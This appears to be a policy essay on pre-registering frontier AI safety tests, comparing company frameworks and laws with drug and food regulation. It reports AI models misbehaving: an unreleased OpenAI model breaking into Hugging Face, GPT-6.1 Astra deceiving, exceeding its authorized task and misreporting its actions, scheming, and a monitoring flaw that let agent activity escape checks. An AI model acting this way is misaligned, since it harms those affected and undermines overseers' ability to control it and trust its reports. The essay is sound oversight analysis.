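Across all 20 models in the study, about 73% of false effects disappeared on the next model in each task. For the food diaries, chance could explain much of this. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so a false effect would disappear 69% of the time by chance. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional statistical test would have required at least 59 times in 100. The retest is still useful because it removes lucky findings, but the result is weaker evidence that slanted prompts stop working when the model changes.

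The study examined AI models as research tools, not their safety. Outside evaluators could commit to a safety test in the same way, and half of the time they would have waited about ten days or less for an eligible model. The method would restrain developers less, because they can use their own models long before release. For example, Grok 4.20 came out six days after the team registered its plan, so xAI's staff had almost certainly been using the model before the registration.

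### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a registered randomized trial of whether AI models help untrained people do laboratory work. Benchmarks can show that a model answers biology questions well, but not whether it provides this kind of help. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organization.

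The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous requests switched off. The assessors did not know which group a participant belonged to. The team registered its statistical analysis plan before learning which results belonged to which group.

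| Analysis | Status | With AI | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | Registered main outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference (P = 0.76) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | Secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | Secondary outcome in a smaller group | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (P = 0.025) |
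| Success on a typical task, from a model combining all the tasks | Added after the results | – | – | 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) |

Someone could have reported only the third row to alarm readers, or only the first to reassure them. Because the team had registered its main outcome, readers know which result the trial was designed to measure. Hong and colleagues label the combined estimate post hoc and say they added it because so few people finished the tasks.

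However, the main result is not strong evidence of safety. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval puts the AI group's success rate between about a quarter of the internet group's and 2.6 times it, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances. These models would not have passed under a plan that required treating them as dangerous until the evidence showed otherwise. They are also well over a year old, and newer ones may help more.

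Even so, this was the largest public trial of its kind. The few earlier hands-on studies tended to be short or to have ten or fewer participants. A registered medical trial by Bean and colleagues, which Gringras cites, found a similar gap between what models can do alone and what people achieve with them. The models alone identified medical conditions with 94.9% accuracy, but people using them did no better than a control group.

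### The UK AI Security Institute's plans

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses "preregistration" for an internal procedure. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's renaming in February 2025, explains that staff design, review and approve their experiments, and draft the report of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. The plan covers the tasks, the human or model scores used for comparison, the scoring, the analysis and the headline statements that staff expect to make.

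The institute adopted the procedure mainly because of time pressure, since planning ahead gives research directors and outside advisers time to find problems. It does not list preventing selective reporting among the procedure's aims, and it does not mention putting its plans in a public registry, so outsiders can't use the plans to check its reports.

The plan includes guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts, tools or settings, which staff work out once they have the model. This is sensible because nobody can know beforehand which prompts will bring out a new model's full ability. To avoid exaggerating that ability, the AI Security Institute tunes its prompts on one set of tasks and tests the model on another.

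When the institute described this procedure, it had not yet decided which results should count as crossing a danger threshold. Its long-term goal was to define those results in advance for each dangerous capability.

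## Do company safety frameworks and laws already commit developers in advance?

Existing frameworks and laws commit AI developers to some things in advance, but not to the details a registered plan would fix. The largest companies publish the dangers they watch for and outline how they will respond. They do not publish the exact tests and passing scores beforehand, and they can rewrite their frameworks. California and the European Union require companies to document such changes and report some results. As of December 2026, neither requires developers to file a plan before running a test.

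### Dangers without passing scores

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way.

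A registered plan could begin with a definition like this. The developer would still have to decide which tests show "meaningful help", how hard to try to get that help from the model, and what score would count as reassuring. The frameworks mostly leave those decisions to staff. Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations and then makes a "holistic" assessment to decide whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk considered the April 2026 version an improvement but objected that it still relied on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

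Companies have a reason to avoid numerical thresholds, because a score that seemed alarming a year ago may mean little once every model exceeds it. Some dangers are also hard to test for. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

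This is a good argument against writing fixed scores into a document meant to last for years, but a weaker one against registering a plan for each model. A framework could keep its general definitions and require staff to deposit the tests, scoring rules and thresholds before each round of testing. If part of the decision had to rest on judgment, the plan could name who would make that judgment and what evidence they would see.

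Wording can be ambiguous even without numbers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower threshold. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, five weeks later. Khurdi had a similar problem with the word "pooled", but discovered it only after the results were in.

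Before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, METR compared the policies of 12 companies. All 12 explained how the company would update the policy. Nine covered how often the company would run evaluations, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven covered elicitation.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's framework did lead to action in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had published that level 16 months earlier. The company was also right to act without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous.

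OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by imposing its strictest security rules on work with Astra and monitoring every use of the model with tools. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

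That break-in exposed a weakness of frameworks that tie safeguards to a model's estimated ability. If the estimate is too low, the safeguards won't take effect, however firmly the developer has committed to them. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

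OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, then restarted it on August 28 under stricter safety and security requirements that it had worked out during the pause. Raising a standard partway through is much less worrying than lowering one, but outsiders had no earlier document to check the decision to resume against.

Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since they were dealing with different models and incidents. But without a common criterion, readers could not tell whether Anthropic had safer models or a more relaxed standard.

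### How Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the ninth, version 3.4, in July 2026. It keeps the old versions online with a dated log of changes, so its revisions are easier to trace than those of most companies.

The October 2024 entry includes a short list of deviations, much like the one a registered plan would require. Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered better. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy called for.

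Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and readers know about them only because it disclosed them. But in three of the four cases, it responded at least partly by changing the policy. For example, it doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, reasonably arguing that rushed elicitation had made the tests worse. The missing elicitation techniques were probably the most serious lapse.

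A later change came closer to a release. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The company logged the revision and described it as minor, but a reader could reasonably ask whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version.

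The largest change came with version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has the company publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. It puts recommendations for the whole industry in one section and commitments related to competitors in an appendix.

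Anthropic said that a company acting alone could not make the old promise work. Semafor quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." If the most careful developer stopped and the others did not, the most powerful models would come from less careful companies. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience and was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

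Many critics believed that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them no longer gave any weight to AI companies' safety commitments, and asks why another company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached one of the thresholds, which adds to the suspicion that the company moved the standard as its models approached it.

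The competition argument deserves some weight, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would set the developer back. In its favor, Anthropic made the change openly and kept the old text available. It had also determined that no model had yet crossed the threshold in question. Under the usual rule for deviations from a registered plan, Anthropic would report, for some time after February 2026, whether each new model would have triggered a pause under version 2.2.

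Anthropic kept revising the policy after that. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May it changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern." An outsider would need to know how recent models had scored to judge whether that change made the threshold easier or harder to reach.

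### A safety goal with a deadline and a test

One item on Anthropic's roadmap looked much like a pre-registration. In February 2026, the company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, said it was moderately confident of success, and promised to report whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'.

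Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between April 20 and September 11. The archive preserves the goal's original wording, so anyone can compare the outcome with it.

The wording let Anthropic decide what made one set of jailbreaks more substantial than another, and Anthropic judged the result itself. It was also testing a tool it wanted to succeed rather than looking for danger in its own model. Even so, the company published a goal, a deadline, a criterion and an outcome without revealing how to build a weapon, and it could do the same for a dangerous-capability test.

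### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Even an exceptionally high score on a test of political persuasion would therefore not trigger the framework's safeguards.

The same revision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Disclosing the exception in advance and announcing its use is better than relaxing requirements without warning. But OpenAI would judge whether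 it had met the conditions, and a rival could trigger the clause at any time.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's new structure is more sensible but "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. A registered plan that promised "stronger safeguards" after a failed test could have the same gap. The plan would also need to state how the developer will test those safeguards and what failure rate it will accept.

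In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again to cover training as well as deployment. Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in prompted the revision, and these are better reasons for one than an approaching launch date. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. According to frontierrisk, only the latest appeared without a press release.

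### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because of its own alignment tests. This is evidence against the view that companies always change their standards to fit the model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intended to offer the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

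Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

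Readers therefore learned the subjects of two tests and the direction of the results. OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores, the number of runs or the threshold when it announced the decision. "Worse than its predecessor" could have been a fixed rule, under which any significant decline blocks a release, or one of many considerations that executives weighed after seeing all the results.

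Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had a procedure. Its safety overview for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that a model had to pass before staff could work with it. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described the company's methods, which include fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Because this description was published two months after the decision, it cannot show what the passing standard was before the tests.

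With a registered plan, OpenAI could have pointed to the dated threshold and shown that it had kept its word, even though that meant giving up a product launch. Instead, people who distrust the company can speculate that the model had some commercial or technical problem, and OpenAI has no simple way to prove them wrong.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. OpenAI may have planned to announce it anyway, but because the newspaper reported it first, the episode is not clear evidence that developers volunteer bad results about models they never release.

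On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for evidence about the safety of training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them. Because this documentation would exist before the run continues, it would be a natural place to register the tests that will follow.

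On November 30, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic also postponed its next model release by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). His statement gives a date for the next decision but no criterion for making it. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors may not punish caution as much as companies fear.

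Both delays show that developers will sometimes hold back a model even when no binding rule requires it, but not how often a developer saw a similar result and released the model anyway.

### California and New York

Legislators have borrowed heavily from the companies' frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

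The law lets each company decide what its thresholds contain, without requiring a benchmark, a passing score or a minimum level of elicitation. A developer could comply more easily with vague thresholds than with precise ones, because violations would be harder to prove. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would expose a company that quietly raised a threshold, but a company could still see a bad score, change the threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. It also does not have to report how the model would have fared under the old version.

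When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years. A summary could still omit individual tests or runs.

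SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

This prohibition could make voluntary pre-registration more valuable. If a company falsely stated that it had fixed its threshold before testing and had reported every run, it could lose money as well as its reputation. A company that says nothing about the tests it left out is harder to punish, because the attorney general would first have to find out about them.

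It is also unclear how much of a company's voluntary framework the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that the law does not require. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore fall outside the legal duty to follow a published framework, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to it.

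New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Neither law creates a registry of planned tests.

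### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how a company can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

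The Code contains more elements of pre-registration than the American laws do. A signatory must write down its acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, normally as measurable tiers of model capability, and explain why they are appropriate. It must allow a safety margin and estimate when its models will exceed tiers they haven't yet reached. If the risk isn't acceptable under these criteria, the company may not release the model. It sends its framework to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, and logs any changes to it and the reasons for them.

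Before release, the signatory must also complete a model report for the AI Office. The report must describe the tests, the scoring and the elicitation, and include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a company from showing the regulator only the answers that look good. The report must also state the conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold, which would partly fill the gap that Reed and colleagues found in 2025.

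Much of this information comes later than it would under pre-registration. The AI Office may have the acceptance criteria before a model goes on sale, but it usually learns about individual tests along with their results. A company could therefore run several versions of a test and describe only the one it preferred. The tiers limit this only if they are specific enough to determine which test counts.

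The public sees less than the regulator because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Doctors, similarly, once saw less of the evidence from antidepressant trials than regulators did. The AI Office can still act on what it receives, which may matter more for safety than publication.

All of these reporting duties depend mainly on a model's release. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had no duty to publish a California transparency report or file a European model report for it. California does require large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries don't go to the public. US clinical trial law had a similar gap for abandoned drugs until 2016. Evaluation results for an abandoned model can be as useful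 to outsiders as those for a released one, especially if the developer later releases a version built on it.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that were under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

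Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

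None of these main provisions requires developers to register test plans or publish every result. The MONITOR Act would come closest to creating the regulator in Kasy and Spiess's model, but that regulator has the plan before the tests begin. The power to approve releases would not be enough, because a company could still run its tests first and build the best application it could from the results. The regulator would also have to make approval conditional on the company filing its plan before testing.

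Some developers want more binding rules. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong." A legal requirement would answer the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment, since competitors would have to follow the same rule.

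### The missing parts of a registered plan

| Instrument | Danger defined in advance | Test and passing score fixed in advance | Response fixed in advance | Duty to report results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Yes, mostly in words | Rarely | In outline, but the company can revise it | Set by the company |
| California's SB 53 | Company must explain how it sets thresholds | No | Company must follow its own framework | Public summaries at release |
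| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes, with measurable tiers where possible | Acceptance criteria, but not a plan for each test | No release if the risk is unacceptable | Detailed report to the AI Office, limited public summary |
| Federal proposals, not law | Would depend on the bill and the regulator | No filing duty in the main provisions | Government could block a model | No general duty to publish every result in the main provisions |

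A developer could fill the second column without a new law. It could deposit a plan for each model with the AI Office or another outside body and cite the plan in the model report. California's ban on misleading statements would then give the developer a legal reason to describe the plan accurately. The regulator would still have to rely on the developer to register every test that mattered.

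## How could outsiders know that a test was left out?

Outsiders can know that a test is missing only if somebody the developer doesn't control learned about it at the time. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and food make this possible by requiring companies, and sometimes their laboratories, to keep or file a record of each study. AI developers run most of their tests on their own computers, and no outside body has a full list. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. These evaluators could eventually check a full list of tests, but OpenAI's first agreements give them only part of the access they would need.

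### Tests without witnesses

Drug companies have hidden many trial results, but they could rarely hide from everyone that a trial had taken place. An ethics board has to approve the trial, hospitals sign contracts, patients sign consent forms and somebody ships the drug, and each of them keeps records that the company cannot delete. The researchers who compared Danish trial protocols with the published articles, for example, got the protocols from ethics committees.

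To run an AI safety test, a developer needs a copy of the model, a file of questions and a scoring program. A test with 400 questions can finish in minutes if the model answers them in parallel. Nobody outside the developer's staff needs to know that the test was run.

A developer can therefore run a test privately and register it once the result is known. Suppose a model is as good as human experts at some dangerous task, and so has about one chance in 20 of passing a 400-question test by luck. The developer could proceed as follows:

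1. It splits a bank of 8,000 questions into 20 sets of 400 and privately runs the test on each set. The chance that the model passes at least one is roughly two in three.
2. It writes a plan that names the set the model passed, and deposits the plan in a public registry.
3. It runs the test again on that set, follows the plan exactly and publishes the result.

A time stamp can prove that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that no test came before it. A developer could run a test privately, register a plan for it after the model passes, and then run it again. If the model gives much the same answers each time, it will probably pass again. The plan's date would be genuine, and a reader who compared the plan with the report would find no deviation. The only false statement would be the developer's assurance that it had not already collected data.

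An honest team can cause the same problem unintentionally. An engineer might run the test to check that the software works, notice the score, and then help choose the threshold.

One remedy is for an outsider to supply new questions after the developer deposits its plan. The model's chance of passing by luck then returns to one in 20, however many times the developer rehearsed in private. But the developer may have learned from the rehearsals which prompts and tools keep the score low, and new questions don't remove that advantage.

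### What counts as one test?

Developers test models throughout training. A company that runs 50 safety tests on each of 200 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) will have 10,000 results before release. If it had to register every test separately, the registry would be too long for anyone to read. But a rule that covered only tests of the final version would let the company choose that version after seeing the scores.

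Testing only the final version of a model can also miss the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development and that such tests could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), wants outsiders to assess the whole training process leading up to a release. Apollo says this assessment can cover the checkpoints, the model's outputs and rewards during training, and the developer's response to warning signs.

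Selective reporting can hide how a developer responded to a warning sign. A developer might see an alarming score at checkpoint 120, train the model to do better on that test, and publish only the clean score from checkpoint 200. Readers would need the first score to judge whether the model had become safer or had only learned to pass the test.

A sensible compromise would be to log every run of a safety test automatically but require advance plans only for tests that will inform a decision to release a model or use it internally. Red-teamers could still explore without filing a plan. For each planned test, the model report would give the number of times the developer had run it or a close variant, the checkpoints tested, and the range of scores. The developer shouldn't decide alone what counts as a close variant.

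### The US regulator's drug file

In the early 1960s the company Richardson-Merrell gave more than 1,000 American doctors over 2.5 million tablets of thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had not approved, and described this as research. Many of the doctors kept poor records, and the FDA struggled to trace the tablets after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Rules that took effect in 1963 required companies to notify the agency before they tested a new drug on people.

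The current system builds up a file on each drug:

1. Before the first human trial in the United States, the company files an investigational new drug application. It contains the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and the trial protocol. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. The company adds the protocol for each new trial before that trial starts.
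3. It reports serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening.
4. Every year it reports the status of each trial that is under way or that ended during the year.
5. When it applies for approval, it submits the trial results and any other relevant safety information it has, including information from abroad.

Companies must also record where they ship the experimental drug, and the doctors running a trial must record how much of it they use. An inspector can compare these records with the trial data. If an application leaves out a trial, the FDA's reviewers can find its protocol in the file and withhold approval. The agency can also order a company to stop a trial during development.

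A company can run a trial abroad without first adding it to its FDA file, although it must disclose the trial when it applies for approval. The FDA also normally keeps the file confidential and won't confirm that it exists unless the company has already made its existence public.

An AI regulator could open a similar file when a company begins training a model and require the company to add each planned test. But the regulator would have no shipping records to check the file against, because copying a model inside a company leaves no trace outside it.

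### The laboratory's master schedule

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories once performed more than a third of the toxicology testing in the United States. In 1976 FDA scientists began to uncover serious problems in its animal studies, and investigators later found that staff had fabricated results. The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules took effect in June 1979, and a jury convicted three of the company's former executives of fraud in 1983.

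Under these rules, a laboratory must keep a master schedule of every safety study it conducts on animals or in test tubes for FDA-regulated products. The schedule is organized by the substance tested and lists each study with the kind of test, the start date, the current status, the company paying for it and the scientist in charge. A study abandoned halfway should still be on the list.

A quality assurance unit keeps the schedule and a copy of every protocol. Its members work for the laboratory but may not take part in the studies they check. They inspect each study while it is in progress and compare the final report with the raw data. An FDA inspector can choose any study on the schedule and ask to see its records, even if the laboratory does not want to discuss it.

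If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not accept its studies in support of an application. The agency can disqualify a laboratory for serious violations. A company may still have to submit unfavorable results from a disqualified laboratory, even though the FDA won't count those studies in the product's favor. Otherwise a company could exclude a bad result by showing that the laboratory had broken the rules.

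The rules exempt basic exploratory studies of whether a substance might be useful. FDA inspectors also don't normally see the quality unit's findings. This lets the unit's staff write candidly, but it hides some problems. A laboratory willing to lie can also leave a study off the schedule. In 2019 LPT, a German laboratory certified under similar rules, faced allegations of falsified results after an activist worked there undercover.

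This is probably the easiest of the three systems for an AI developer to copy. A few employees who don't report to the team building the model could keep a list of every safety test, including abandoned ones. An outside auditor could pick entries at random and ask for the results, so the list would not need to be public.

### Europe's rule for food-safety studies

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses products such as pesticides, additives and genetically modified crops, largely using studies that companies pay for. In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban the weedkiller glyphosate and to reform how regulators obtain such studies. Partly in response, the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 27, 2021.

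A company must now notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of each study it commissions or carries out to support an application. The notification gives the study's title, scope, laboratory, starting date and planned completion date, and EFSA expects it before the study begins. If the laboratory is in the EU, it must separately notify EFSA of the study and name the company. When the application arrives, EFSA compares it with both sets of notifications.

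| Problem | Consequence, unless the company has a valid justification |
|---|---|
| The application relies on a study that the company did not notify | The application is invalid. The company can notify the study late and reapply, but EFSA waits six months from the notification before it begins checking the new application. |
| The application omits a study that the company did notify | The application is invalid. The company must reapply with the missing study, and EFSA waits six months before it begins checking. |
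| EFSA discovers during its assessment that a notified study is missing or incomplete | EFSA's deadline stops running until six months after the company supplies the data. |

The European rule requires both the company and the laboratory to give notice of a study, so a company that wants to hide one needs the laboratory to stay silent too. The laboratory has little to gain from that. The penalty also takes effect without a lawsuit. US officials have to decide to pursue a fine for missing trial results, whereas under the European rule a company is delayed by at least six months unless it can justify the omission.

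However, when a company does its own testing, there is no separate laboratory whose notification can be compared with the company's. Laboratories outside the EU don't have to notify EFSA unless an agreement with their country requires it. EFSA publishes the notifications only after it receives an application and decides what must stay confidential, so the public may never hear about studies of a product that the company abandons.

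Companies withheld studies before the rule. In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén of Stockholm University looked at 35 studies that companies had submitted to US regulators on whether pesticides harm the developing brain. The companies had not given nine of them to the EU authorities. Mie and Rudén identified an actual or potential effect on regulation for seven of the nine. They could detect the omissions only because US regulators had the studies.

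No comparable check appears to exist for studies that began after March 2021. EFSA has turned away applications over missing notifications, so it does apply the rule, but many of these omissions may have been clerical. If neither the company nor the laboratory notified EFSA of a study, the study would not appear in EFSA's figures.

AI developers are like the company that does its own testing. But some hire outside groups to build or run tests, and a regulator could require those groups to notify it separately.

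### Registries, logs and whistleblowers

A model registry doesn't show which tests a company ran. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model meets the criteria for "systemic risk", and the Commission must publish a list of such models. Outsiders could use the list to notice that a model has no public safety report. But if a report contains 11 tests, they still can't tell whether the company ran 11 or 30.

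Outsiders could find omitted tests by comparing the published results with a log of every test run, if the log were complete. A developer can make the log hard to alter by including in each entry the hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. Deleting one entry then changes every later hash. If the developer sent the latest hash to an outside body each day, it could not remove a bad result the following week without being detected.

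But an employee could run a test outside the logging software, so that it never entered the log. This could also happen by accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluator METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

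Outsiders could not detect an unreported test by tracking computing power, because the test would use too little to notice. A test with 400 questions and 50,000 tokens per answer uses 20 million tokens, while a large developer's models process trillions a day.

An outside body can reduce the problem by keeping the test questions itself. If the developer never gets a copy, it can't practice on the real questions, and the outside body can count every attempt. Arena had such a record for the private variants that Meta tested. The outside body would have to publish its count for readers to benefit. It would also need access to unreleased models, which raises security problems. The developer could still practice on similar questions.

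Employees know about tests that outsiders can't see. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. But leaving a test out of a model report may not break any rule. A registry in which companies publicly promise to report every run would make whistleblowers more effective, because an employee who knew of unreported runs could point to a false statement.

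### What embedded evaluators can check

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization GovAI, note that on-site evaluators may be better at spotting omissions because they can compare the developer's account with what happens in practice. For example, they might be able to check what the company publishes against its logs and what its staff tell them.

The first two attempts were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring system. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them and requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

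In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
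- Each company admits several organizations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
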